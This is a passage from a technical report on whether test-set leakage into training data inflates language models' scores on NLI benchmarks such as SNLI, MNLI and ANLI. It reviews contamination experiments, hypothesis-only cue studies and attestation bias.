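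GPT-3's result on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, shows how to check for differences in difficulty. The search flagged 29% of the items, and accuracy was three points lower on the rest. Brown and colleagues found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. They suspected that the flagged items were easier, but they could not prove it and marked the PIQA score with an asterisk. An evaluator with a positive EPG on SNLI could run the same check with a small model from the same family.

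### *Lost in Inference*

The most direct estimate for SNLI comes from Madaan and colleagues, who trained two models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. The models used the Llama 3 architecture, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and were trained on 2 trillion tokens of public web text, code and reasoning data.

They flagged items by their share of 8-gram matches with this training data and calculated the EPG at a series of thresholds. All the items came from development sets.

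| Dataset | Items | Items flagged | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9,842 | A large part at low thresholds | Near zero |
| MNLI | 9,815 | A large part at low thresholds | Near zero |
| αNLI | 1,532 | A large part at low thresholds | Near zero |
| HANS | 30,000 | Almost none | Near zero |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | Almost all at the lowest threshold | Erratic, with a jump at the lowest threshold |

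αNLI is a related task in which the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events. On ANLI, the EPG shot up when the threshold was so low that hardly any clean items remained. Madaan and colleagues put this down to the small size of the clean set, because the estimate moved erratically as items returned to it. They conclude that leakage does not explain the high scores on these benchmarks.

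If the search flagged half of SNLI's development set and the model's accuracy was 80%, the error term in the formula for *z* would be about 0.6 points. An inflation of two points from the flagged items should therefore have been visible, but the 0.12 points that RedPajama's copies could add would not have been.

The 70B model's result is more relevant to published scores than the 8B model's. The 8B model never did better than chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS during its 2 trillion tokens of training. Recalling memorised labels raises a score most when a model is otherwise at chance, and recalling just 10% of the SNLI labels would have raised the 8B model's score by nearly seven points. The model was therefore evidently not using stored labels, at least in a prompt that asks for a letter.

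Madaan and colleagues don't report whether any of the matches included a label. If the matches were mostly public captions, as they suspect, the result is weak evidence of what a model would do with a labelled copy of the file.

Any leaked items that the 8-gram search missed, such as very short or paraphrased ones, would have stayed in the clean set and pulled the EPG towards zero. The EPG would also not reflect exposure to SNLI's training split, since training on the task should raise accuracy on both flagged and unflagged items.

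Finally, the estimate is for two models built for the study. The paper's main accuracy figures are for released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which had different training data. All of these were base models, without the instruction tuning that could have added labelled SNLI items.

### Planting SNLI items in BERT's training data

Leaking test items on purpose avoids most of these problems. The researcher adds a random selection of test items to the training data and keeps the others out, so any systematic difference in accuracy between the two groups must come from the training.

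Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled items from SNLI, SST-2 and SST-5. BERT is an older kind of language model that learns by filling in masked words, and SST-2 and SST-5 are sets of film-review sentences with two and five sentiment labels. From each dataset, they added 1,000 training items and 1,000 test items to the pre-training data and held out another 1,000 test items. They later fine-tuned the model on the same training items.

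They defined two measures, both in percentage points:

- **Memorisation** is the difference in accuracy between planted and unplanted test items when the pre-trained model has to fill in the masked label, before any fine-tuning.
- **Exploitation** is the difference in accuracy between the same two groups on the actual task, after fine-tuning.

Exploitation is an estimate of *r* − *a* in the inflation formula. The groups are random samples of the same test set, so they should not differ systematically in difficulty.

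With 200 copies of the SST-5 items in 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one. In that second case, the model could fill in many of the labels from the text, but it made almost no use of them after fine-tuning.

Magar and Schwartz show the SNLI values only in a graph and describe the trends as roughly the same across the three datasets. With 100 copies, exploitation in the smaller BERT model was 2 to 6 points when there was little Wikipedia text, and it fell as they added more. In the larger model, exploitation began at 300 million tokens and reached 2 to 4 points.

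These models were poor at SNLI, so remembering labels could have raised their scores a lot, but it added at most a few points. The smaller model got between 47% and 58% of the unplanted items right, depending on the amount of Wikipedia text, while the standard BERT model with the same fine-tuning got 68%.

If *r* − *a* is six points, the top of the range, a leak like RedPajama's would inflate the score by 0.07 points and one like Dolma's by 5.4. The second figure is probably far too high for a leak with only a few copies. A hundred copies of 2,000 labelled SNLI pairs would make up several per cent of a 60-million-token corpus, and no web corpus is likely to contain anything close to that share.

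The other experiments varied the conditions, mostly with SST-5:

- **Copies.** Ten copies gave 2.1 points of exploitation. Fifty gave 7.7, and ten copies read five times gave 6.9, so what matters is how often the model reads an item.
- **Timing.** Exploitation was as high as 17 points when all the copies came in the first third of training, and it vanished when they came in the last third. SNLI and SST-2 showed a similar trend.
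- **Model size.** The larger model memorised more in almost every setting, though it did not always exploit more.
- **Batch size.** Smaller batches, which give each item more influence on the model, increased both measures.

Results from BERT may understate the risk for current models. BERT masks only 15% of tokens in training, so with 200 copies it would have had to predict each label about 30 times. A GPT-style model predicts every token, so it would have had to predict the label in all 200 copies. Magar and Schwartz cite research in which masked models memorised about a tenth as much as GPT-style models.

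### What happens in larger models

In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to compare the effect of leaking only the test inputs with that of leaking the labels too. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) rose from 9.1 without leakage to 9.8 with the passages leaked and 11.5 with the passages and answers leaked. On SST-2, the closest of their tasks to NLI, the model scored 48.3% without leakage, 54.9% with the text leaked and 51.0% with the text and labels leaked. Guessing between the two SST-2 labels would score about 50%, so none of the three models had really learned the task.

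On several tasks, scores peaked at around 10 copies, and at 20 copies they were sometimes lower than the uncontaminated model's.

For larger models, how memorised items fade during training becomes important. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted benchmark questions in the training data of models of several sizes. In a model with 124 million parameters and 7 billion training tokens, four copies of each question raised accuracy on the planted questions by five points. A single copy could add up to three points when a model trained on the amount of text that the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for its size.

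The effect faded with enough further training on other text, which Bordt and colleagues confirmed by continuing to train OLMo-7B. Based on their analysis of how quickly models forget, they infer that Llama 3 405B has forgotten the data from the start of its training.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with seven benchmarks. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount, the effects of 144 copies and of the smallest number of copies were still statistically significant, but the effects of the numbers in between were not. They suspect the groups of questions differed in difficulty. Even an experiment with planted leaks can give a misleading estimate if the groups are too small for random differences to even out.

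Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed that problem by training models in pairs. (The first author is not the Wei of the FLAN paper.) The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with test items added, each a random number of times from 0 to 256. The first model's answers to those items show what the second would probably have answered without the leak.

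They found that models memorised an item less when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus, and that models could forget items from early in training that did not come up again. For BERT, by contrast, early copies had the largest effect on the task. BERT's learning rate fell steadily through a very short training run, so late items had little influence, and little text followed the early ones to displace them. The newer result is a better guide to a modern language model.

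Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which for the 8B model is over 100 times the compute-optimal amount under the Chinchilla scaling laws. The effect of a few copies of SNLI near the start of training would probably have faded long before the end. The effect of copies in the last stage of pre-training, or in the fine-tuning data, would not have had time to fade.

None of the Hubble benchmarks is an NLI dataset. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used the 8B pair to simulate test sets with 30% of the items leaked. The table gives the typical error, in points, from using the inflated score without correcting it. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun-like blank refers to, and PopQA consists of open questions about facts.

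| Benchmark | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| MMLU | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| PopQA | 11.6 | 24.0 |

Dividing by 0.3 gives a rough value for *r* − *a*, the gain on the leaked items. With 64 or 256 copies of each leaked item, the gain is about 15 points for WinoGrande, 44 for MMLU and 80 for PopQA. A memorised answer helps most when the model could not have guessed it. SNLI leaves less to gain than any of these datasets because it has only three possible labels and strong models already score around 90%. With a single copy of each leaked item, the typical error for MMLU was only 1.8 points.

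Two other studies also suggest that the effect of contamination depends on model size. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 20 released models on contaminated and clean items. Contamination did not raise scores uniformly, but larger models seemed to benefit more from it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2026) cites a translation experiment in which planted sentence pairs inflated the scores of an 8B model more than those of a 1B model. Neither result shows how many points an SNLI score would gain.

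### A newer experiment with private answers

In the experiments so far, a model could often work out the right answer without having seen it before. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026, a different Singh from the one behind EPG) uses tasks where a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Each task has a key and four possible values, and the correct value is an arbitrary fact in a private list. The chosen value goes into a database query or a short Python program, which is then run and checked. A model that has never seen the list should be right 25% of the time.

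There were 2,048 of these tasks. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model on each type of task, using small add-on sets of weights called adapters. Singh trained one copy on the answers to half of the tasks and the other copy on the answers to the rest. Each task therefore had one copy trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty cancelled out.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the original tasks and the gain in points on three versions of them. The renamed version uses different names for tables, columns or data fields.

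| Model and task type | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Gain | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Paraphrasing the task hardly reduced the gain, so rewording a leaked test may not remove the inflation. The larger model gained more on the database tasks and less on the Python ones.

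Although the models had trained on each answer 64 times, in two formats, they gained only 4% to 14% of what perfect recall would have given. If a model recalled SNLI labels at those rates, a leak like Dolma's would add between 0.4 and 1.3 points instead of nine.

Those rates may not be typical, though. Singh set the adapters' strength to between 0.28 and 0.44 and sampled the models' answers with some randomness, especially for Gemma on the database tasks. Other settings could have produced larger or smaller gains. Singh also notes that the experiment measures deliberate exposure after pre-training, which may work differently from a few stray copies on the web. And a model can usually work out an SNLI label from the sentences, so a stored answer helps it less than it would with an arbitrary fact.

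### Testing the estimates against a known answer

Because the Hubble models come in pairs, researchers can also use them to test the clean-subset method. For each condition, Wei and colleagues simulated 1,000 test sets of 500 MMLU items, with 30% of the items leaked, and tried to recover the score of the model that was not trained on the leaked items.

They used a version of EPG that flags items by Min-K%++, the token-probability score from the previous section, instead of by n-gram overlap. This version chooses the threshold that gives the largest gain. The table shows the typical remaining error in points, with their own method in the last column.

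| Leaked items | No correction | EPG | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Medium difficulty, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |

EPG worked well when the leak was heavy and the leaked items were a random sample. When each item had leaked only once, correcting the score by EPG was much worse than not correcting it. When the leaked items were easy, the model would have got most of them right anyway, so dropping them removed points that were not due to leakage.

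When the leak is light, a method that looks for the largest gain is more likely to report a false gain than to miss a real one. This lends some support to the SNLI result in *Lost in Inference*, where Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain at any threshold. However, they flagged items by n-gram overlap, so the error rates in the table may not apply to their result.

The combined method needs two estimates for each item. One is *q*, the probability that it leaked, and the other is *s*, the probability that the model would have got it right without the leak. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item contributes

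*qs* + (1 − *q*)*y*

to the corrected score. An item that almost certainly did not leak keeps its actual result. One that almost certainly did gets the estimate of what the model would have done, which Wei and colleagues based on the confidence of a second model.

They propose that developers calibrate *q* by "spiking" their training data, which means adding a few test items a known number of times. Ten such items were enough in the simulation of heavy leakage. Estimating *s* took several hundred items that all had to be free of leakage.

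That requirement is hard to meet for SNLI, because a developer would first have to either search the corpus and remove every other copy or write new items. The leakage estimate is easier to get because it does not have to come from SNLI. In the simulations, *q* worked about as well on heavily leaked benchmarks when the planted text was Wikipedia passages.

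## Ruling out cues in the dataset

A model can also do well on SNLI test items it has never seen by using cues in the dataset. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use certain words for certain labels. An evaluator who suspects that a model is recalling labels has to rule out these cues first.

### What the hypotheses give away

The usual check is a hypothesis-only baseline. A researcher trains a classifier on hypotheses and their labels, without the premises, and tests it on new hypotheses. If the dataset had no cues, the classifier could do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right slightly more than a third of the time on both SNLI and MNLI.

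*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier whose only inputs were single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two halves of MNLI. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a small neural network, which scored 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. Stronger classifiers find more cues. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reached 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI with RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same kind as BERT. It still reported 48.2% on ANLI, even though that dataset's writers were trying to fool a strong model.

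Gururangan and colleagues traced the cues in SNLI to a few ways of writing a hypothesis quickly:

| Label | Typical cue words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, (at) least | Replace something specific with something general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail or reason that the caption does not mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny what the caption describes, or replace it |

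*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) analyses a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, in which the word "sleeping", for example, occurs 1,747 times, and 84% of those hypotheses are contradictions. Most of the photos show people doing something, so a worker can contradict almost any caption by writing that the person is asleep. One example on the Stanford NLP Group's page pairs a man inspecting a uniform with "The man is sleeping", and all five annotators chose "contradiction". The label is correct, but a classifier could have guessed it from the hypothesis alone.

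No single word accounts for much of the classifier's 67%. "Sleeping" occurs in only about 3% of contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many cues. Length is also a cue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

Some of the cues may come from Stanford's instructions to the workers. The example about the dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailment and a purpose, "to catch a stick", in its neutral hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues think this example influenced what the workers wrote. It may influence language models too. When Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4 the same instructions, 97% of its hypotheses containing "outdoors" were entailments.

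### Two meanings of "label leakage"

Saxon and colleagues call these cues "single sentence label leakage". An item's wording reveals its label, so a dataset can have this problem before anyone has published it or trained a model on it. Deleting SNLI from a training corpus would not fix it. A paper that reports label leakage in SNLI may therefore be about crowdworkers' habits rather than training data. In this report, "leakage" always means leakage into training data.

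Translation doesn't remove the cues either. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual classifier on MNLI's English hypotheses alone, and it scored 55.0% on XNLI's translated hypotheses, where chance is 33.3%. The cues must therefore lie partly in what the hypotheses mean.

The two kinds of leakage can still be connected, because a model can learn the cues from SNLI's training split. Showing that a model uses cues is therefore evidence that it isn't recalling the test items, but not that it never saw the training split.

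### SNLI's hard subset

Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to divide the test set into "easy" items, which it got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. About a third of SNLI's test set is hard by this definition. They then tested three leading models of the time, all trained on complete SNLI items. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Full test set | Easy items | Hard items |
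|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

The last column probably underestimates what these models would score without cues, because the hard subset contains items whose cues point to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis with the word "sleeping" in it. A model that gives cues any weight will do worse on these than on items with no cues.

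The hard subset also has cues of its own. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing the contradictions containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) reports another cue, found in samples of almost 300 items from each subset. The researchers ranked the hypotheses for each premise by how many words and phrases they shared with it, and this crude method worked better on the hard items than on the easy ones.

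The gap between the two subsets can help with the question of recall. Suppose a model has memorised the labels of a random fraction *m* of the test set. Its scores on both subsets rise towards 100%, and the gap shrinks to

(1 − *m*) × (easy accuracy − hard accuracy),

where the two accuracies are what the model would have had without recall. DIIN's gap of 20.7 points would fall to about 10 if it had memorised half the labels, and to zero if it had memorised them all. A clear gap is therefore evidence against wholesale memorisation. A small one is ambiguous, because a model that is good at inference would have a small gap too.

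### Whether models use the cues

A strong hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model could ignore the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether models do, by rewriting the premises of 300 SNLI test items that were likely to contain cues. Each new premise makes a different label correct for the same hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the label is "contradiction". The new premise puts her in the Sahara, so the label becomes "entailment".

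A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI gave the new label for 73% of the edited items on average, compared with 91% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Its lowest score was 42%, when the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". So the model mostly used the premise, though the cues probably misled it on some items. Edits like these would also expose a model that recognised the hypothesis and recalled its old label.

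Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each item's premise with one from another item chosen at random, which normally makes the right answer "neutral". They took the items that a model had originally labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and counted how often it changed its answer. Models trained on MNLI changed their answers on only 47% to 82% of these items.

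GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its answers when the prompt had no solved examples, but only 62.0% with three per label. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised the dataset. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since memorised labels should also have affected its answers when the prompt had no examples. GPT-3 may have learned some of the cues from the examples.

They left SNLI out because "neutral" was the right label for only 70% of the 50 swapped SNLI pairs they checked by hand. Two random captions are often both about a man, and they can contradict each other because SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo.

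### Removing words from the items

A more drastic test damages both sentences. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed all the nouns from MNLI items, turning "The third plant was a different type from the first two" into "The third was a different from the first two". A BERT model trained on intact MNLI items still got 69.8% of the damaged ones right, compared with 83.7% of the intact ones. A follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022), found that performance also stayed high on most of the other GLUE tasks.

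If a large language model labelled damaged items correctly, it might be recognising the items and recalling their labels, or it might be using cues that survived the damage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to distinguish between these explanations in their November 2026 study.

They tested eight language models. Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3 have downloadable weights, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are hosted. For comparison, they also tested several fine-tuned encoders, which are models like BERT and RoBERTa that output a label directly. They perturbed the inputs in 19 ways, by removing one class of words at a time, keeping only certain classes, shuffling the words or dropping the premise. They used ten or fewer of these perturbations on the hosted models.

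Since the models' scores on intact items differ, the study reports the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

The larger OLMo 3, for example, scored 90.8% on intact MNLI items and 73.3% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so *R* is (73.3 − 33.3) / (90.8 − 33.3), or 70%. A model whose accuracy doesn't fall has an *R* of 100%, and one that drops to chance has an *R* of 0%.

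### Correcting for answer bias

Damaged sentences also push language models towards a single answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items, up from 52% with intact sentences. Muse Glimmer did so for 96%. Such a model may still assign "contradiction" a higher probability for some items than for others, but its accuracy does not reflect that if "neutral" is always the most probable answer.

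Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated a centred accuracy. If *s*(*i*, *a*) is the model's score for answer *a* on item *i*, the prediction becomes the answer with the highest value of

*s*(*i*, *a*) − average of *s*(*j*, *a*) over all items *j* with the same perturbation.

Suppose "neutral" has an average log-probability of −0.3 and "contradiction" has one of −2.0. On a particular item they score −0.8 and −1.2, so the uncorrected answer is "neutral". After centring, "neutral" is 0.5 below its average and "contradiction" is 0.8 above its own, so the answer becomes "contradiction". The correction doesn't use the gold labels, so it can't introduce the right answers.

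Using centred accuracy can make a large difference. With nouns removed from MNLI, DeepSeek retained 22% of its above-chance performance by ordinary accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not provide the scores needed for this correction, so their figures may be too low.

### MNLI against ANLI

The table gives *R* in per cent, with the three rounds of ANLI averaged. An asterisk marks uncorrected accuracy, and a dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

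| System | No nouns, MNLI | No nouns, ANLI | Shuffled, MNLI | Shuffled, ANLI | No premise, MNLI | No premise, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa* | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 46 | 15 | 27 | 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 52 | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 52 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 32 | 18 | 17 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 46 | 26 | 26 | 37 |
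| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 29 | 33 |
| Mistral Large 3* | 36 | 23 | – | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7* | 43 | 38 | – | – | – | – |

Without nouns, every system that answers directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, did not follow this pattern, but its figures come from only 400 items per task. Without the premise, the pattern is much less clear, and three of the six models retained more on ANLI than on MNLI. Many ANLI hypotheses are about subjects with Wikipedia articles, so these models may have known some of the answers.

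Two results make memorisation a less likely explanation for the difference, even though MNLI is the older dataset. RoBERTa, which learned the task from MNLI's training split, retained the most on MNLI. The two OLMo 3 models, which trained on the same data, retained almost the same share on MNLI, although larger models generally memorise more.

### Testing recall against cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then compared groups of items for which recall and cues lead to different predictions:

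| Comparison | If the model recalls items | If the model uses cues |
|---|---|---|
| Items whose text is in the training data, against the rest | Seen items lose less | No difference |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, against the rest | No difference | Easy items lose less, unless the damage removes the cue words |
| New items in MNLI's style, against new items without cues | No difference | Items in MNLI's style lose less when the cue words remain |

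In the first comparison, an item counted as seen if its premise turned up in a search of the OLMo 2 corpus. Four open-weight models, four datasets (MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI) and five perturbations gave 80 comparisons of seen and unseen items. Seven had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, some favouring seen items and some unseen ones. About four such intervals would be expected by chance if exposure made no difference. The average difference was −0.8 points.

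This is good evidence that having trained on the premise does not help, but much weaker evidence about whether the models recall labels, because a premise alone does not reveal the label. The hypotheses would have made a better test, but the search found too few to compare. Another limitation is that, for Qwen and Muse Glimmer, "seen" means seen in another model's corpus.

The second comparison used a classifier that scores 54.3% on MNLI from the hypotheses alone. For the larger OLMo 3, easy items lost 7.5 points less than hard ones when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo 3 and Qwen showed the same pattern, though for Qwen the difference between easy and hard items was only 2.0 points when the nouns were removed.

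The advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, with these three models losing 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones. This perturbation removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never", which are among MNLI's strongest cues. It also removes adjectives and adverbs, so the loss of negation words may not explain the whole effect. Still, recall does not obviously explain why the advantage reversed under this perturbation.

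The other five models did not show this pattern consistently on MNLI. Muse Glimmer showed an advantage for easy items in only two conditions, and DeepSeek only without the premise. Mistral and Grok showed none. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts. These models might use cues that the classifier missed, such as word overlap between the two sentences. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept that the hosted models, whose training data are closed, may have memorised MNLI.

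### The 368 new items

The best evidence comes from items the tested models cannot have seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and current-events pages written after 1 September 2026. They had two models that were not being tested, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write a hypothesis for each label in two styles. For the MNLI style, they gave these two models MNLI's own instructions and some of its training pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, they told them to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

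Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers. Removing items whose labels differed from the intended answers left 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without cues. The other 52 of the 368 items are pairs of sentences from earlier and later versions of new Wikipedia articles. The table gives *R* as a percentage for the two written styles.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
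|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3* | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7* | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models retained more on the items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested this way retained more on the cue-free items. Recall cannot explain either result, because the models had no memorised copies of these items.

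With so few items, each figure has a standard error of roughly six points, so DeepSeek's four-point difference means little on its own. The agreement between the eight models is more convincing, although their results are not independent because they all answered the same items. Without nouns, easy items in the MNLI style also lost 11 to 28 points less than hard ones, and this time the hosted models showed the effect too.

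Every model also retained more on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI itself, the opposite of what we would expect if recall had been helping on MNLI. But these items have stronger cues than MNLI. The classifier that gets 54.3% on MNLI's hypotheses gets 65.5% on the MNLI-style ones and 41.9% on the cue-free ones.

Language models seem to exaggerate the habits of human writers. When Proebsting and Poliak had three models rewrite part of SNLI, hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the rewritten versions, up from 72% on the original. The new items therefore show that cues alone can produce this kind of robustness, but not that cues account for all of it on MNLI.

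The items have other weaknesses. Most got a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, which could explain some of the difference between the styles. The study used only one prompt template per task, so other wordings could give different figures.

### What this means for ordinary scores

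Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that robustness to damaged input comes from cues, not memorisation. This conclusion is only about damaged items, so we can't infer from it how many points leakage adds to a score on intact ones.

A model might recall an item only when the wording is intact. Its ordinary score would then be inflated, but its score with the nouns removed would not. Singh's *LeakScale* experiment makes this plausible, because renaming the data fields in leaked Python tasks cut one model's gain by more than half.

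The comparison of seen and unseen items has a similar limitation, because it measures how much accuracy each group lost. If recall raised accuracy on seen items by five points both before and after the damage, the two groups would lose the same amount and the comparison would show no difference. Detecting the inflation requires comparing the groups' accuracy on intact items, as the clean-subset method does.

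The models' scores on the undamaged new items don't rule out leakage either. Leakage would normally make scores lower on new items than on MNLI, and these were higher, at 93% to 100%. But the new items were easier than MNLI, because those on which the volunteers disagreed with the intended answer had been removed.

The same scores suggest that strong models hardly need cues when the sentences are intact. All eight scored at least 93% on the cue-free items, only 1 to 5 points below their scores on the items in MNLI's style. A high score on a dataset full of cues could therefore come from real inference, though the score alone cannot prove it.

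None of these experiments used SNLI. Its hypotheses reveal more about the label than MNLI's do, so models might retain even more of their performance on it. But many of SNLI's cues are nouns and verbs, such as "animal", "instrument", "cat" and "sleeping". Removing the nouns would delete some of these cues, and keeping only nouns and verbs would preserve them, so the reversal seen on MNLI might not appear even in a model that relied on cues. A better test for SNLI would choose which words to remove by how strongly each one predicts a label.

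## Ruling out remembered facts

Leaked labels and dataset cues both come from the benchmark, but a model can also get an NLI item right because other text in its training data states that the hypothesis is true. Many news articles mention that Google owns YouTube, so a model trained on them may answer "entailment" to that hypothesis whatever the premise says. This is called attestation bias, and deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not remove it.

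*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, by McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), is the main study of the bias. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B, all long superseded. Most of their experiments used Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements in which the premise and hypothesis mention the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. They kept the items where entailment holds in only one direction. The test set has 1,784 of these, half of them entailments, and "neutral" and "contradiction" count as a single answer, "not entailment".

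### Google and YouTube in both directions

Buying a company normally makes the buyer its owner, but an owner may have founded the company instead. The table shows two pairs of items based on this difference, with the answer a model would give if it ignored the premise and considered only whether the hypothesis is true.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from belief |
|---|---|---|---|
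| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Entailment | Entailment |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | Not entailment | Entailment |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | Not entailment | Not entailment |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | Entailment | Not entailment |

The first and third items are consistent with the bias, so a correct answer to either is no evidence that the model used the premise. The other two are adversarial, because a model that answers from belief will get them wrong.

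McKenna and colleagues gave a model each hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They called a hypothesis "attested" if the model answered "true". Because this label comes from the model's answer and not from a search of its training data, an attested hypothesis need not have appeared there in those words.

The models' beliefs are a poor guide to the labels. GPT-3.5's beliefs agreed with the correct answer on 947 of the 1,784 Levy/Holt items, or 53%. On RTE-1, the first of the annual challenges that make up RTE, they agreed on 447 of 800, or 56%. The other two models' figures were at most 56% on Levy/Holt and 60% on RTE-1. Chance is 50% on both datasets, so a model that guessed would gain between 3 and 10 points by answering from its beliefs instead. The bias affects which items a model gets wrong more than it affects the total score.

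### The random-premise control

The first control breaks the link between premise and hypothesis but leaves the hypothesis alone:

1. Ask the model whether each hypothesis is true, without showing it the premise.
2. Replace the relation in the premise with one from another item, keeping the same names. The new relation must suit the same types of thing, such as a person and a place.
3. Change every label to "not entailment", and check a sample by hand for accidental entailments.
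4. Compare how often the model still answers "entailment" for attested and unattested hypotheses.

In one item, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" becomes "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis still describes Bush as a politician from Texas. The hypothesis remains true, but the new premise no longer supports it.

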